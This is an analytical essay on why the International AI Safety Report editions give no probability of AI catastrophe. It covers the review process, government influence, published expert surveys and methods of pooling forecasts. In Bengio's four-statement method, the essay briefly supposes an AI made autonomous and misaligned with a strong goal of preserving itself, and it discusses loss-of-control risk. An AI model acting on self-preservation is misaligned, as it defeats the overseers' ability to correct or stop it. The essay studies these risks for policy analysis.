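The 2025 Report did present AI somewhat more warmly at the start than the Interim Report had. Bengio and the writing group added a sentence to the introductory page saying that AI helps people and organisations be more effective most of the time and in most applications. They may have added it in response to Seoighe or another reviewer, or for reasons of their own.

Neither the 2025 Report nor the 2026 Report has a section for differing views. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the procedures also allowed dissent in footnotes, members could choose not to publish their objections, and the rules formally covered only the first two editions. Seoighe stayed on the panel. If he or anyone else still objected to the tone in 2025, the writers may have responded with edits that readers cannot see.

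### How the review changed after 2024

Bengio took input on the Interim Report from a small group, which included the writers, the senior advisers, experts on particular sections and a very limited set of civil society organisations. He excluded representatives of private companies to avoid conflicts of interest. There was at least one exception, Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, whom Japan had nominated to the panel.

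Companies first served as reviewers for the 2025 Report, which lists 14 of them in its acknowledgements, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, along with 19 civil society organisations. The 2026 Report lists 18 companies, now including OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations. AI companies could therefore comment on an assessment of their own products, and a company could have reasons to resist a high probability of catastrophe.

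Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, told The AI Policy Podcast that the organisers designed the process so that writers did not have to accept such comments from industry or government. He recalled that one very prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph in the chapter on capabilities and failed to get it changed. This is a single anecdote from someone with an interest in showing that the process was independent, and it concerns capabilities rather than the likelihood of catastrophe. Still, it is more direct evidence of how the writers handled pressure than any official statement of their independence.

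By 2026 the review had two rounds. Outside specialists read early drafts, then the panel, the senior advisers, and the companies and civil society organisations read a consolidated draft. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the writing team considered the feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate".

The 2026 Report also describes the panel more narrowly. It keeps the 2024 description of the panel's role, which was to advise the chair on the content of the Report, but adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The front of the Report no longer names the nominees. It lists only countries and organisations and refers readers to a website for the members.

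The added sentence makes clear that governments did not dictate the findings, and it lets a government take part without seeming to support regulation. Bengio and the writing group had already used it in the second Key Update in November 2025, when the panel still had representatives from 30 countries. That was one more than it would have in February, so the sentence was not simply a response to the last departure from the panel.

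According to the disclaimer in the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, the text does not represent the views of the chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. In the 2026 version, this becomes "does not *necessarily* represent". All three versions add that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. So Bengio, as chair, controlled the wording of a document that officially did not express his opinions. A chair who takes that seriously would leave out his own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even with full power to include it.

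Narrowing the scope of the 2026 Report was another editorial decision. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", though he didn't say with whom, and that it would help the Report complement the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The narrower scope also moved the series away from Seoighe's request for more on democracy and human rights.

### Government nominees and the summits

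About half of the national nominees to the panel that advises Bengio worked for their own governments' ministries or agencies, according to a membership list from July 2025. They included France's national AI coordinator, a director general in Türkiye's technology ministry and the chief scientific adviser of the UK's technology department. Others were academics, such as the nominees of Brazil, Chile and India.

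According to the same notice, the members, besides advising, "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". That gave Bengio a practical reason to care whether they were comfortable with the text, because an official who found it embarrassing could promote it half-heartedly or not at all. Many ministries would have found a headline probability of human extinction harder to promote than a summary of expert debate. This is an inference from the nominees' jobs, and no nominee is on record saying it.

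Politicians also wrote forewords. In the Interim Report, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised to guard vigilantly against "downside risks and harms". In 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the Report would "build trust, enable adoption" and help AI bring prosperity. The forewords are separate from the scientific text, but they show what the sponsoring governments wanted to emphasise at the time.

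The summits changed in the same direction. The first was an "AI Safety Summit", the third an "AI Action Summit" and the fourth an "AI Impact Summit". According to a podcast from Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the United States signed the declaration at Bletchley, and at the Seoul summit companies made safety commitments and a smaller group of governments issued a statement on cooperation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and the UK declined to sign the Paris declaration. In the same month, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, which hosted the Report's secretariat, as the AI Security Institute.

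### The United States and the 2026 Report

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' nominee on the panel for the first two editions. The July 2025 list names Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, as his replacement. The country list in the 2026 Report does not include the United States. A short summary on Bengio's website, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), gives the number of nominating nations as 29, down from 30.

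The counts suggest that the United States left between the second Key Update on 25 November 2025 and 3 February 2026, when the full edition was published. That day, TIME's newsletter *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the Report, crediting reporter Harry Booth. Bengio confirmed the refusal, saying that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

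The newsletter described the Report as "cosigned" by 30 governments and international organisations, but it is unclear what signing meant. The published procedures contain no step at which governments sign anything, and the 2026 Report describes the panel's contribution as technical feedback. A government that signed off was most likely agreeing to be listed as a nominating country, which is much less than endorsing each finding.

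The reason for the refusal is also unknown. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have objected to the content, perhaps the passages on severe risks. Or they may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

Later events fit the second explanation a little better. The United States took part only at working level in the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption and economic growth. This suggests a general attitude toward international AI bodies, but doesn't rule out a specific objection to the Report.

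Neither explanation connects the refusal to a probability of catastrophe. The United States declined to sign the 2026 Report even though it contained no such number. A government that dislikes talk of AI danger would presumably dislike a high probability even more, but if the writers left one out to keep US support, they did not succeed.

### What the contributors have said

Besides the panel, five people had the most influence over the text. Bengio chaired all three editions. For the first two, Sören Mindermann was scientific lead and Daniel Privitera was lead writer. Clare and Carina Prunkl were lead writers for the third. None of the five appears to have explained publicly why the Report gives no probability of catastrophe.

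Clare came closest, and his explanation was technical. On The AI Policy Podcast, he called loss of control a complex and fraught risk, and said the writers tried to analyze it by breaking it down into the capabilities an AI system would need. He added that he didn't think anyone had a clear model of which capabilities would be required, or at what level. Without such a model, an estimate of P(capability), the first factor in the previous section's equation, would be mostly guesswork. But Clare was describing how the section works, not answering a question about probabilities, and he didn't say that he or anyone else had rejected a probability estimate.

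Clare also recalled that governments wanted the series because the countries at Bletchley had heard views ranging from "very hyped-up" to "very Doom-focused", with little agreement on the technical facts. One interpretation of his account, which he did not state himself, is that a chair with that brief might reasonably fear that giving a number would lead people to assign him to one side before they read the evidence.

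Clare and Casper were open about uncertainty. Before the recording, they searched the 2026 Report for words such as "uncertain", "unclear", "debate" and "lacking", and found 283 instances in about 150 pages, or nearly two per page. Casper took this as a lesson in humility about what anyone knows. Clare, the lead writer, also said that it is tempting to throw up one's hands about the future pace of AI progress, but that doing so is not very useful for readers. He gave this as a reason for including scenarios and forecasts of capabilities. He therefore saw value in making uncertainty concrete, so a general dislike of numbers is less likely to be why the Report gives no probability of catastrophe.

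### Bengio's own estimate

Bengio has discussed such probabilities in his own name. In July 2023, before the series began, the Australian broadcaster ABC quoted him as putting the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%.

That figure cannot simply replace the one missing from the Report, because it has no stated period, does not define a catastrophe, and is more than three years old. It would probably have placed him in the Report's "modest-likelihood" camp, but that is also a guess, since the Report gives no range for "modest".

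His more careful treatment is a method for producing a number. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to assign a probability, or a whole probability distribution, to each of four statements. Statement A is about dangerously powerful AI becoming possible. The other three assume that A is true and that society makes no relevant structural or regulatory change:

- B: someone intentionally instructs such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
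- C: someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences protect us from catastrophe.

One way to combine the answers is

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B or C, given A) × (1 − P(D))

where P(D) is the probability that the defences hold once B or C has happened. Take invented figures of 80% for A, 50% for B or C, and 70% for D. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. A reader who agrees with everything except the last figure, and trusts the defences at 95%, gets 2%. The exercise makes it easy to see where two people disagree.

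Bengio, the Report's chair, also tells forecasters to assume no relevant change in government action. The Report could have set out the same four statements and described the range of expert opinion on each, with or without numbers. The two-factor passage in the 2025 Report does part of this. So Bengio knew how to put the question in a form that allows an estimate, and he had no objection in principle to asking people for one.

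Bengio has also argued that policymakers don't need to settle on a probability first. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that experts may disagree on the probability of various outcomes and still generally agree that some major risks deserve attention. If he brought that view to the Report, he may have considered a probability unnecessary for its purpose and a dispute over one a distraction.

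In an interview with Transformer for the launch of the 2026 Report, Yoshua Bengio answered some questions explicitly as a researcher and not as chair. One was whether anyone would solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, before AI transforms society. He said, "I really don't know."

As co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, he chose language similar to the Report's. Xinhua quoted him in July 2026 as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. That statement would be true whether the probability was 1% or 60%. He therefore avoids a number in his official statements for both bodies, though he invites one in his personal writing. This is consistent with him thinking that his own estimates don't belong in an official assessment, whatever governments may want.

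### Whether fear of politicisation shaped the wording

The claim that the writers avoided a probability because they feared a political reaction is an inference. No contributor has given that reason, and it appears in no published document. The documented facts are that governments nominated the panel, one nominee objected to the tone, and the United States declined to back the third edition.

The political mood around AI safety changed too late to explain why the report originally gave no probability of catastrophe. The writers finished the 2025 Report on 5 December 2024, before the Trump administration took office and two months before the Paris summit. By then they had produced two editions without a probability, under sponsors who still spoke readily about AI safety.

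Political pressure could have influenced the 2026 wording. Between the second and third editions, the writers dropped the three camps of expert opinion from the summary's paragraph on loss of control, including the statement that some experts consider that outcome likely. They could have made the cut to avoid alarming a sceptical government, to shorten the summary, or because the sentence about the camps cited no source.

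Bengio and the writers could also have avoided giving a number without anybody asking them to, and perhaps without discussing it, because they knew from the start that dozens of governments would read the drafts and that officials would have to promote the result. This kind of pressure would be harder to detect, since it would leave no trace in the procedures or in a dissent. The best evidence would be the early drafts and the panel's comments on them. The case for political influence would be strong if a draft contained a range of probabilities that disappeared after the panel's review. If no draft ever contained one, the writers more likely left it out because of the evidence they had, or because of what they thought of the estimates other people had already published.

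## Why existing probability estimates were not adopted

Other researchers had published probabilities of AI catastrophe before the Interim Report came out in May 2024, but the Interim Report quoted none of them. Its section on loss of control comes closest to explaining why. Bengio and the writing group wrote there that no agreed method existed for assessing the likelihood, that little research had assessed the risk, and that expert opinion "can provide alternative guidance, but it cannot replace research".

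This warning about evidence is sound. A vote by a thousand engineers who have never inspected a bridge measures their confidence that it will hold, not its strength. But the warning applies equally to the sentence about the three camps, which also describes expert opinion. If the International AI Safety Report could state that some experts consider loss of control likely, it could also have stated how many AI researchers in a survey put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

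So these two points, like Principle 8, are stronger reasons against presenting a survey average as the Report's own estimate than against reporting survey figures at all, because a survey is research into what experts believe.

### The Report's standard for sources

The writers of the Interim Report did not restrict themselves to peer-reviewed work, because the field moves too quickly. They promised instead to cite only high-quality sources, and they listed six criteria. A good source

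- makes an original contribution that advances the field
- engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately
- discusses possible objections in good faith
- describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of methods critically
- points out the limitations of those methods
- has influenced the scientific community.

The largest survey of AI researchers appears to meet this standard. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran it in October 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They registered their analysis plan in advance, compared the answers with those from earlier surveys, and discussed at length why a reader might distrust the results. The survey advances the study of expert opinion, even if it doesn't advance the study of the risk itself, and the criteria concern the quality of the research, not whether its respondents are right.

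The Report's leaders also knew about the survey. The survey's list of participants includes Bengio and Casper, and its acknowledgements include the Report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, for help with the research.

Bengio and the writing group gave no source for the three camps in the 2025 Report. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues cited two surveys of catastrophe probabilities as evidence that experts disagree about how likely and how severe loss of control would be, but they gave none of the surveys' figures. One survey was by Grace and colleagues, and the other was a smaller one by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

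Bengio also left the 2023 survey's figures out of a paper he co-wrote outside the Report. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the survey to show that many researchers think loss of control could lead to human extinction, but says only that opinions on the probability vary. No government panel reviewed that paper for the Report, so the omission slightly weakens the case that political pressure kept the figures out of the Report.

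### What the estimates measured

Estimates from two large exercises were available by May 2024. One was a survey in which Grace and colleagues emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The other was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, called the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but rejected using its results.

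Two more sets of estimates appeared after the 2026 Report, so it could not have cited them. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results of a survey run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It surveyed the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who are questioned repeatedly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. That survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

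| Exercise | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none stated | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues | the same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | none stated | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause the same outcome | next 100 years | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
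| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | by 2100 | median 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, if AI progress is rapid | the same event | by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
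| Saeri and colleagues | one kind of AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 | means of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys answered before AI agents did much useful work, so their answers are not good evidence of the field's current opinion. But those were the figures available when the first two editions were written.

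In the survey's first two rows, the median probability was 5% for extinction caused by AI advances and 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. These can't both describe what the same group believed, because the second event is a special case of the first and can't be more probable. Grace and colleagues showed each respondent only one wording, assigned at random. The same gap appeared in their 2022 survey, so it is probably not due to sampling error. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

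The effects were much larger among non-experts. Grace and colleagues described a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other improbable events and their odds. AI researchers are more used to small numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

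Field found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. A survey average across the whole profession therefore includes many people who have hardly studied the risk of catastrophe. A survey limited to AI safety specialists would overrepresent people who were already worried about AI, because they are more likely to enter the field. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. This could be because studying the risk raises people's estimates, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

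*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of selection. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the survey's first wording fell in the range of 40% to 60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and they also answered more than two years after the researchers did.

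People who publish their own figures are an even less representative group. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several, from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and the people listed define doom differently. The figures also differ widely among those who have worked on the International AI Safety Report. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a senior adviser to the Interim Report, and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the 2026 Report.

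### A $100 billion loss is not extinction

The result from Saeri and colleagues is the most alarming in the table. Their experts put the mean probability of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. This result is also the easiest to misread, because these figures are for a scenario in which governments and companies add no further precautions. If they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps, the probability stays above 10% for five of the 24 risks and above 5% for all 24.

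But these probabilities cover more than extinction. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. An expert could therefore rate a risk at 20% without expecting it to kill anyone.

For scale, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion in the United States alone. The Delphi study would count only the losses that AI caused, but the comparison shows that a "catastrophic" loss could look ordinary. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when their pilot tests showed that some AI risks might already be causing that much damage every year.

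A much stricter definition gives much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues noted that forecasting tournaments which required about 800 million deaths had produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The two sets of forecasters were estimating different events, so the gap doesn't show that they disagree.

Nor can a reader add the 24 figures together. Suppose that 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

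1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the risks always occurred together, it would be 10%. The actual figure depends on how strongly the risks are connected, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about. They also let the experts rate only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people, who may have been especially worried about risks in their own specialty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also answered a question about smaller disasters, which allows a rough check on the Delphi panel's figures. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031 of any kind of AI disaster above this fairly low threshold. The Delphi panel gave higher figures for several *single*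 kinds of risk. The difference may come partly from intangible harms, which only the Delphi panel counted, and partly from the experts, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk could be more concerned than their peers.

The institute's figures for the deadliest catastrophes are conditional on how fast AI progresses. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and for 2030 it is more than 12 times as high. To get a single probability from these figures, a reader must decide how likely each scenario is.

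The 2025 Report did something close to this in words when it judged the arrival of dangerous capabilities separately for extremely rapid and for slower progress. This approach suggests that an assessment could give numbers without claiming to know how fast AI will advance. But nobody seems to have asked experts about every step on the way to a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability into four components and reports finding no expert estimates of any of them.

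### Five experts and three averages

Even with an agreed event and period, the writers would have had to choose how to combine the answers. For example, five hypothetical experts might put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The mean is 13.2%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%. Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

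odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The five answers correspond to odds of about 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1. Multiplying these together and taking the fifth root gives pooled odds of about 0.0226. Converting back gives

0.0226 / (1 + 0.0226) ≈ 2.2%

So the same five opinions yield 13.2%, 5% or 2.2%, and the highest result is six times the lowest. The methods also react differently when one person's answer changes:

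| The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| as above | 13.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| the lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| the highest rises from 50% to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 3.4% |

If the most sceptical expert's estimate drops from one in ten thousand to one in a million, or even to zero, the median stays the same and the mean barely changes. The geometric mean of the odds falls by more than half in the first case, and it is zero if any expert answers zero.

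The right way to pool the five experts' answers depends on how the reader interprets them. Someone who believes one of the experts is correct, but has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean. Someone who thinks all five are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, has a reason to prefer the geometric mean. The choice can change a decision that relies on the pooled figure.

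Forecasters disagree about how to combine estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and argued that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. When discussing the work online, Bates conceded that there was also a reasonable case for simple means.

The 2023 survey has the same problem as the invented group. The first wording of its question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. A writer could have quoted the median to reassure governments or the mean to alarm them. The gap also affects comparisons between exercises, since Saeri and colleagues reported means and the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians.

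This is a good argument against a single pooled number, but not against publishing the whole distribution. The Report could have said that between 41% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment at 10% or more. That statement requires no averaging and gives some idea of how large each camp is.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

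The most developed argument against using such figures comes from two people who worked on the Report. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was a senior adviser to the Interim Report and the 2026 Report. Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, was in the writing group for the 2026 Report. They made the argument in an essay published in the summer of 2024, after the Interim Report, so the essay can't have influenced that edition. Narayanan may have made the same points as an adviser, but there is no public record of it.

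Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to the people it burdens, such as companies that want to release their models openly. A forecaster could justify a forecast with past cases, a theory, or a record of good predictions, but they argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes for past cases, but none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model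 of technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that a forecaster's good track record would prove very little about whether to trust their judgement here. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event, and forecaster G also knows it but never says less than 1%. G therefore rates a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times too high, but loses hardly any points for this because such events almost never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that, if F and G forecast different sets of events of every degree of likelihood, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F came out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

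These numbers are so large partly because of the set-up. If F and G forecast the *same* events, and each event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand forecasts would usually be enough to tell F and G apart under the logarithmic rule. But those forecasts would have to cover a thousand rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe that skill at forecasting them would carry over to forecasting it. So the calculation overstates how hard it is to detect exaggeration in general, but its conclusion about AI catastrophe still holds.

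Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to say 1%. Election results would reveal a biased group of forecasters within a few years, but there is no comparable test for extinction forecasts.

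They mention that forecasters might also *underestimate* the risk, but set this aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictive policies. That may be fair in a debate about regulation, but it doesn't apply well to the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no policy. Its readers need to know about errors in both directions.

The tournament is the best empirical support for their argument. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates of 1% or lower. Participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. If the estimates were driven by evidence, they should have converged after participants had shared their evidence for months.

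Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only present researchers' aggregate numbers. They do support predictions of AI milestones and economic effects, which can be checked within a few years. The 2026 Report likewise includes forecasts of capabilities but none of catastrophe, although nothing shows that its writers took the idea from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

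### Replies to the argument

One reply is that words express the same judgements as numbers, only less clearly. A person who calls loss of control "implausible" is judging its likelihood on the same thin evidence as a person who says 0.1%. If the evidence is too weak to support "5%", it is also too weak to support "modest-likelihood", which could mean 5% or 25%.

An example from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay supports this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought this figure was about a thousand times too high for the label, and used the episode to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But the number was also useful, because nobody would have noticed how much risk Khan's optimism allowed for if she had said only that she was optimistic.

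Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that "5%" carries undue authority because it looks like a measurement, whereas readers know that "modest" is vague. The risk of misleading readers is real, and probably greater in a government-backed scientific report than on a forecasting website. Giving a range with an explanation would reduce that risk, though journalists would probably quote one end of the range.

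Another reply to the essay, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), concerns learning from mistakes. It argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. It adds that probabilities can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions instead of replacing them. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, which has an obvious interest in the usefulness of forecasts, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

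Nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction, so forecasters can only be held accountable for their forecasts of nearer, smaller events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how strict such scoring can be. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had been whether governments would "probably take action soon", both sides could have claimed to be right.

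Numerical estimates also let readers see when opinion changes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which AI researchers expected human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question. Such a large shift in 14 months is a reason to distrust the forecasts, but readers can at least see it. They cannot tell whether opinion changed when the Report replaced "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood".

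Skill at near-term questions helps in estimating the probability of catastrophe only to the extent that it carries over to questions about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no evidence that it does. Someone who has predicted AI capabilities well for ten years surely knows more than a random guesser about the speed of progress. But that record may help very little with other parts of the problem, such as whether a very capable system would turn against its users.

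One reader of the essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Another comment strengthens their case. It pointed out that a forecaster can ask what an asteroid would do if nobody intervened, but that AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product. Saeri and colleagues tried to deal with this by asking experts about two policy scenarios, but conceded that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

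Grace and colleagues took a position between the two sides. They warned that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and that question wording affects answers in ways that cast doubt on even the averages. But they also wrote that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on", and that researchers who know the technology are among the best placed to make them. They wanted readers to weigh the survey alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting experts.

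The Report could have cited the survey without endorsing any number, using a few sentences to give the question, the response rate, the spread of answers and how the wording affected them. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably still object, because a policymaker in a hurry might remember "5%" and forget those details.

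## The capability forecasts and scenarios added in 2026

The 2026 Report contains capability forecasts and four scenarios for how far AI might advance by 2030. Bengio announced both in his foreword, where he wrote that the writers had used new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to help policymakers understand "the range of potential outcomes despite the uncertainty involved".

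The forecasts and scenarios are all in the section on AI capabilities by 2030. They cover what AI might be able to do, how widely people might use it and how much electricity it might need, but not how likely it is to cause harm.

### The forecasts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel supplied the forecasts on mathematics, electricity and driverless cars. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author, had argued against using probabilities of extinction in policy but supported predictions of AI milestones. The forecast about the pace of AI research came from a separate pilot study with 18 participants.

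| Question | Who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| What score will AI reach on FrontierMath, a mathematics test? | panel experts | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 |
| What share of US electricity will AI use by the end of 2030? | panel experts | 7.4% |
| How widely will people use driverless cars in 2030? | panel experts | no figure, only that use will "still be limited" |
| Will six years' worth of AI progress happen within two years, before 2029? | 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters | 20% and 8% |

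FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge AI systems. The 55% in the table is a test score, and the experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach it by 2027. The best systems scored under 2% when the test came out in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 25% in 2025. Bengio and colleagues called the problems in the forecast "undergraduate-level", but they wrote in a technical supplement that about half of FrontierMath requires graduate-level knowledge and another quarter is research-level. Checking the forecast would require knowing which problems count.

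The forecast about the pace of research comes from METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If developers double both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, effective compute rises fourfold.

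The threshold is very high. The Report estimates that computing power has recently grown about fivefold a year and that algorithms have improved about threefold, or about fifteenfold a year combined. Over six years, that is growth by a factor of 15⁶, or about 11 million. The question was roughly whether that much growth could happen in two years.

METR also asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Bengio and colleagues wrote that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", which is true only of the superforecasters.

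The Report gives no measure of how much the experts disagreed in the panel's forecasts, although Bengio had said that the aim was to show a range. The experts disagreed widely on other questions. One was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the bottom quarter put it at 30%, according to a blog post about the panel by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The panel's overall forecast was 60%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

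The Report's word "limited" also hides substantial disagreement about driverless cars. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster expected them to have 2.2% of the ride-hailing market in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, more than three times as high.

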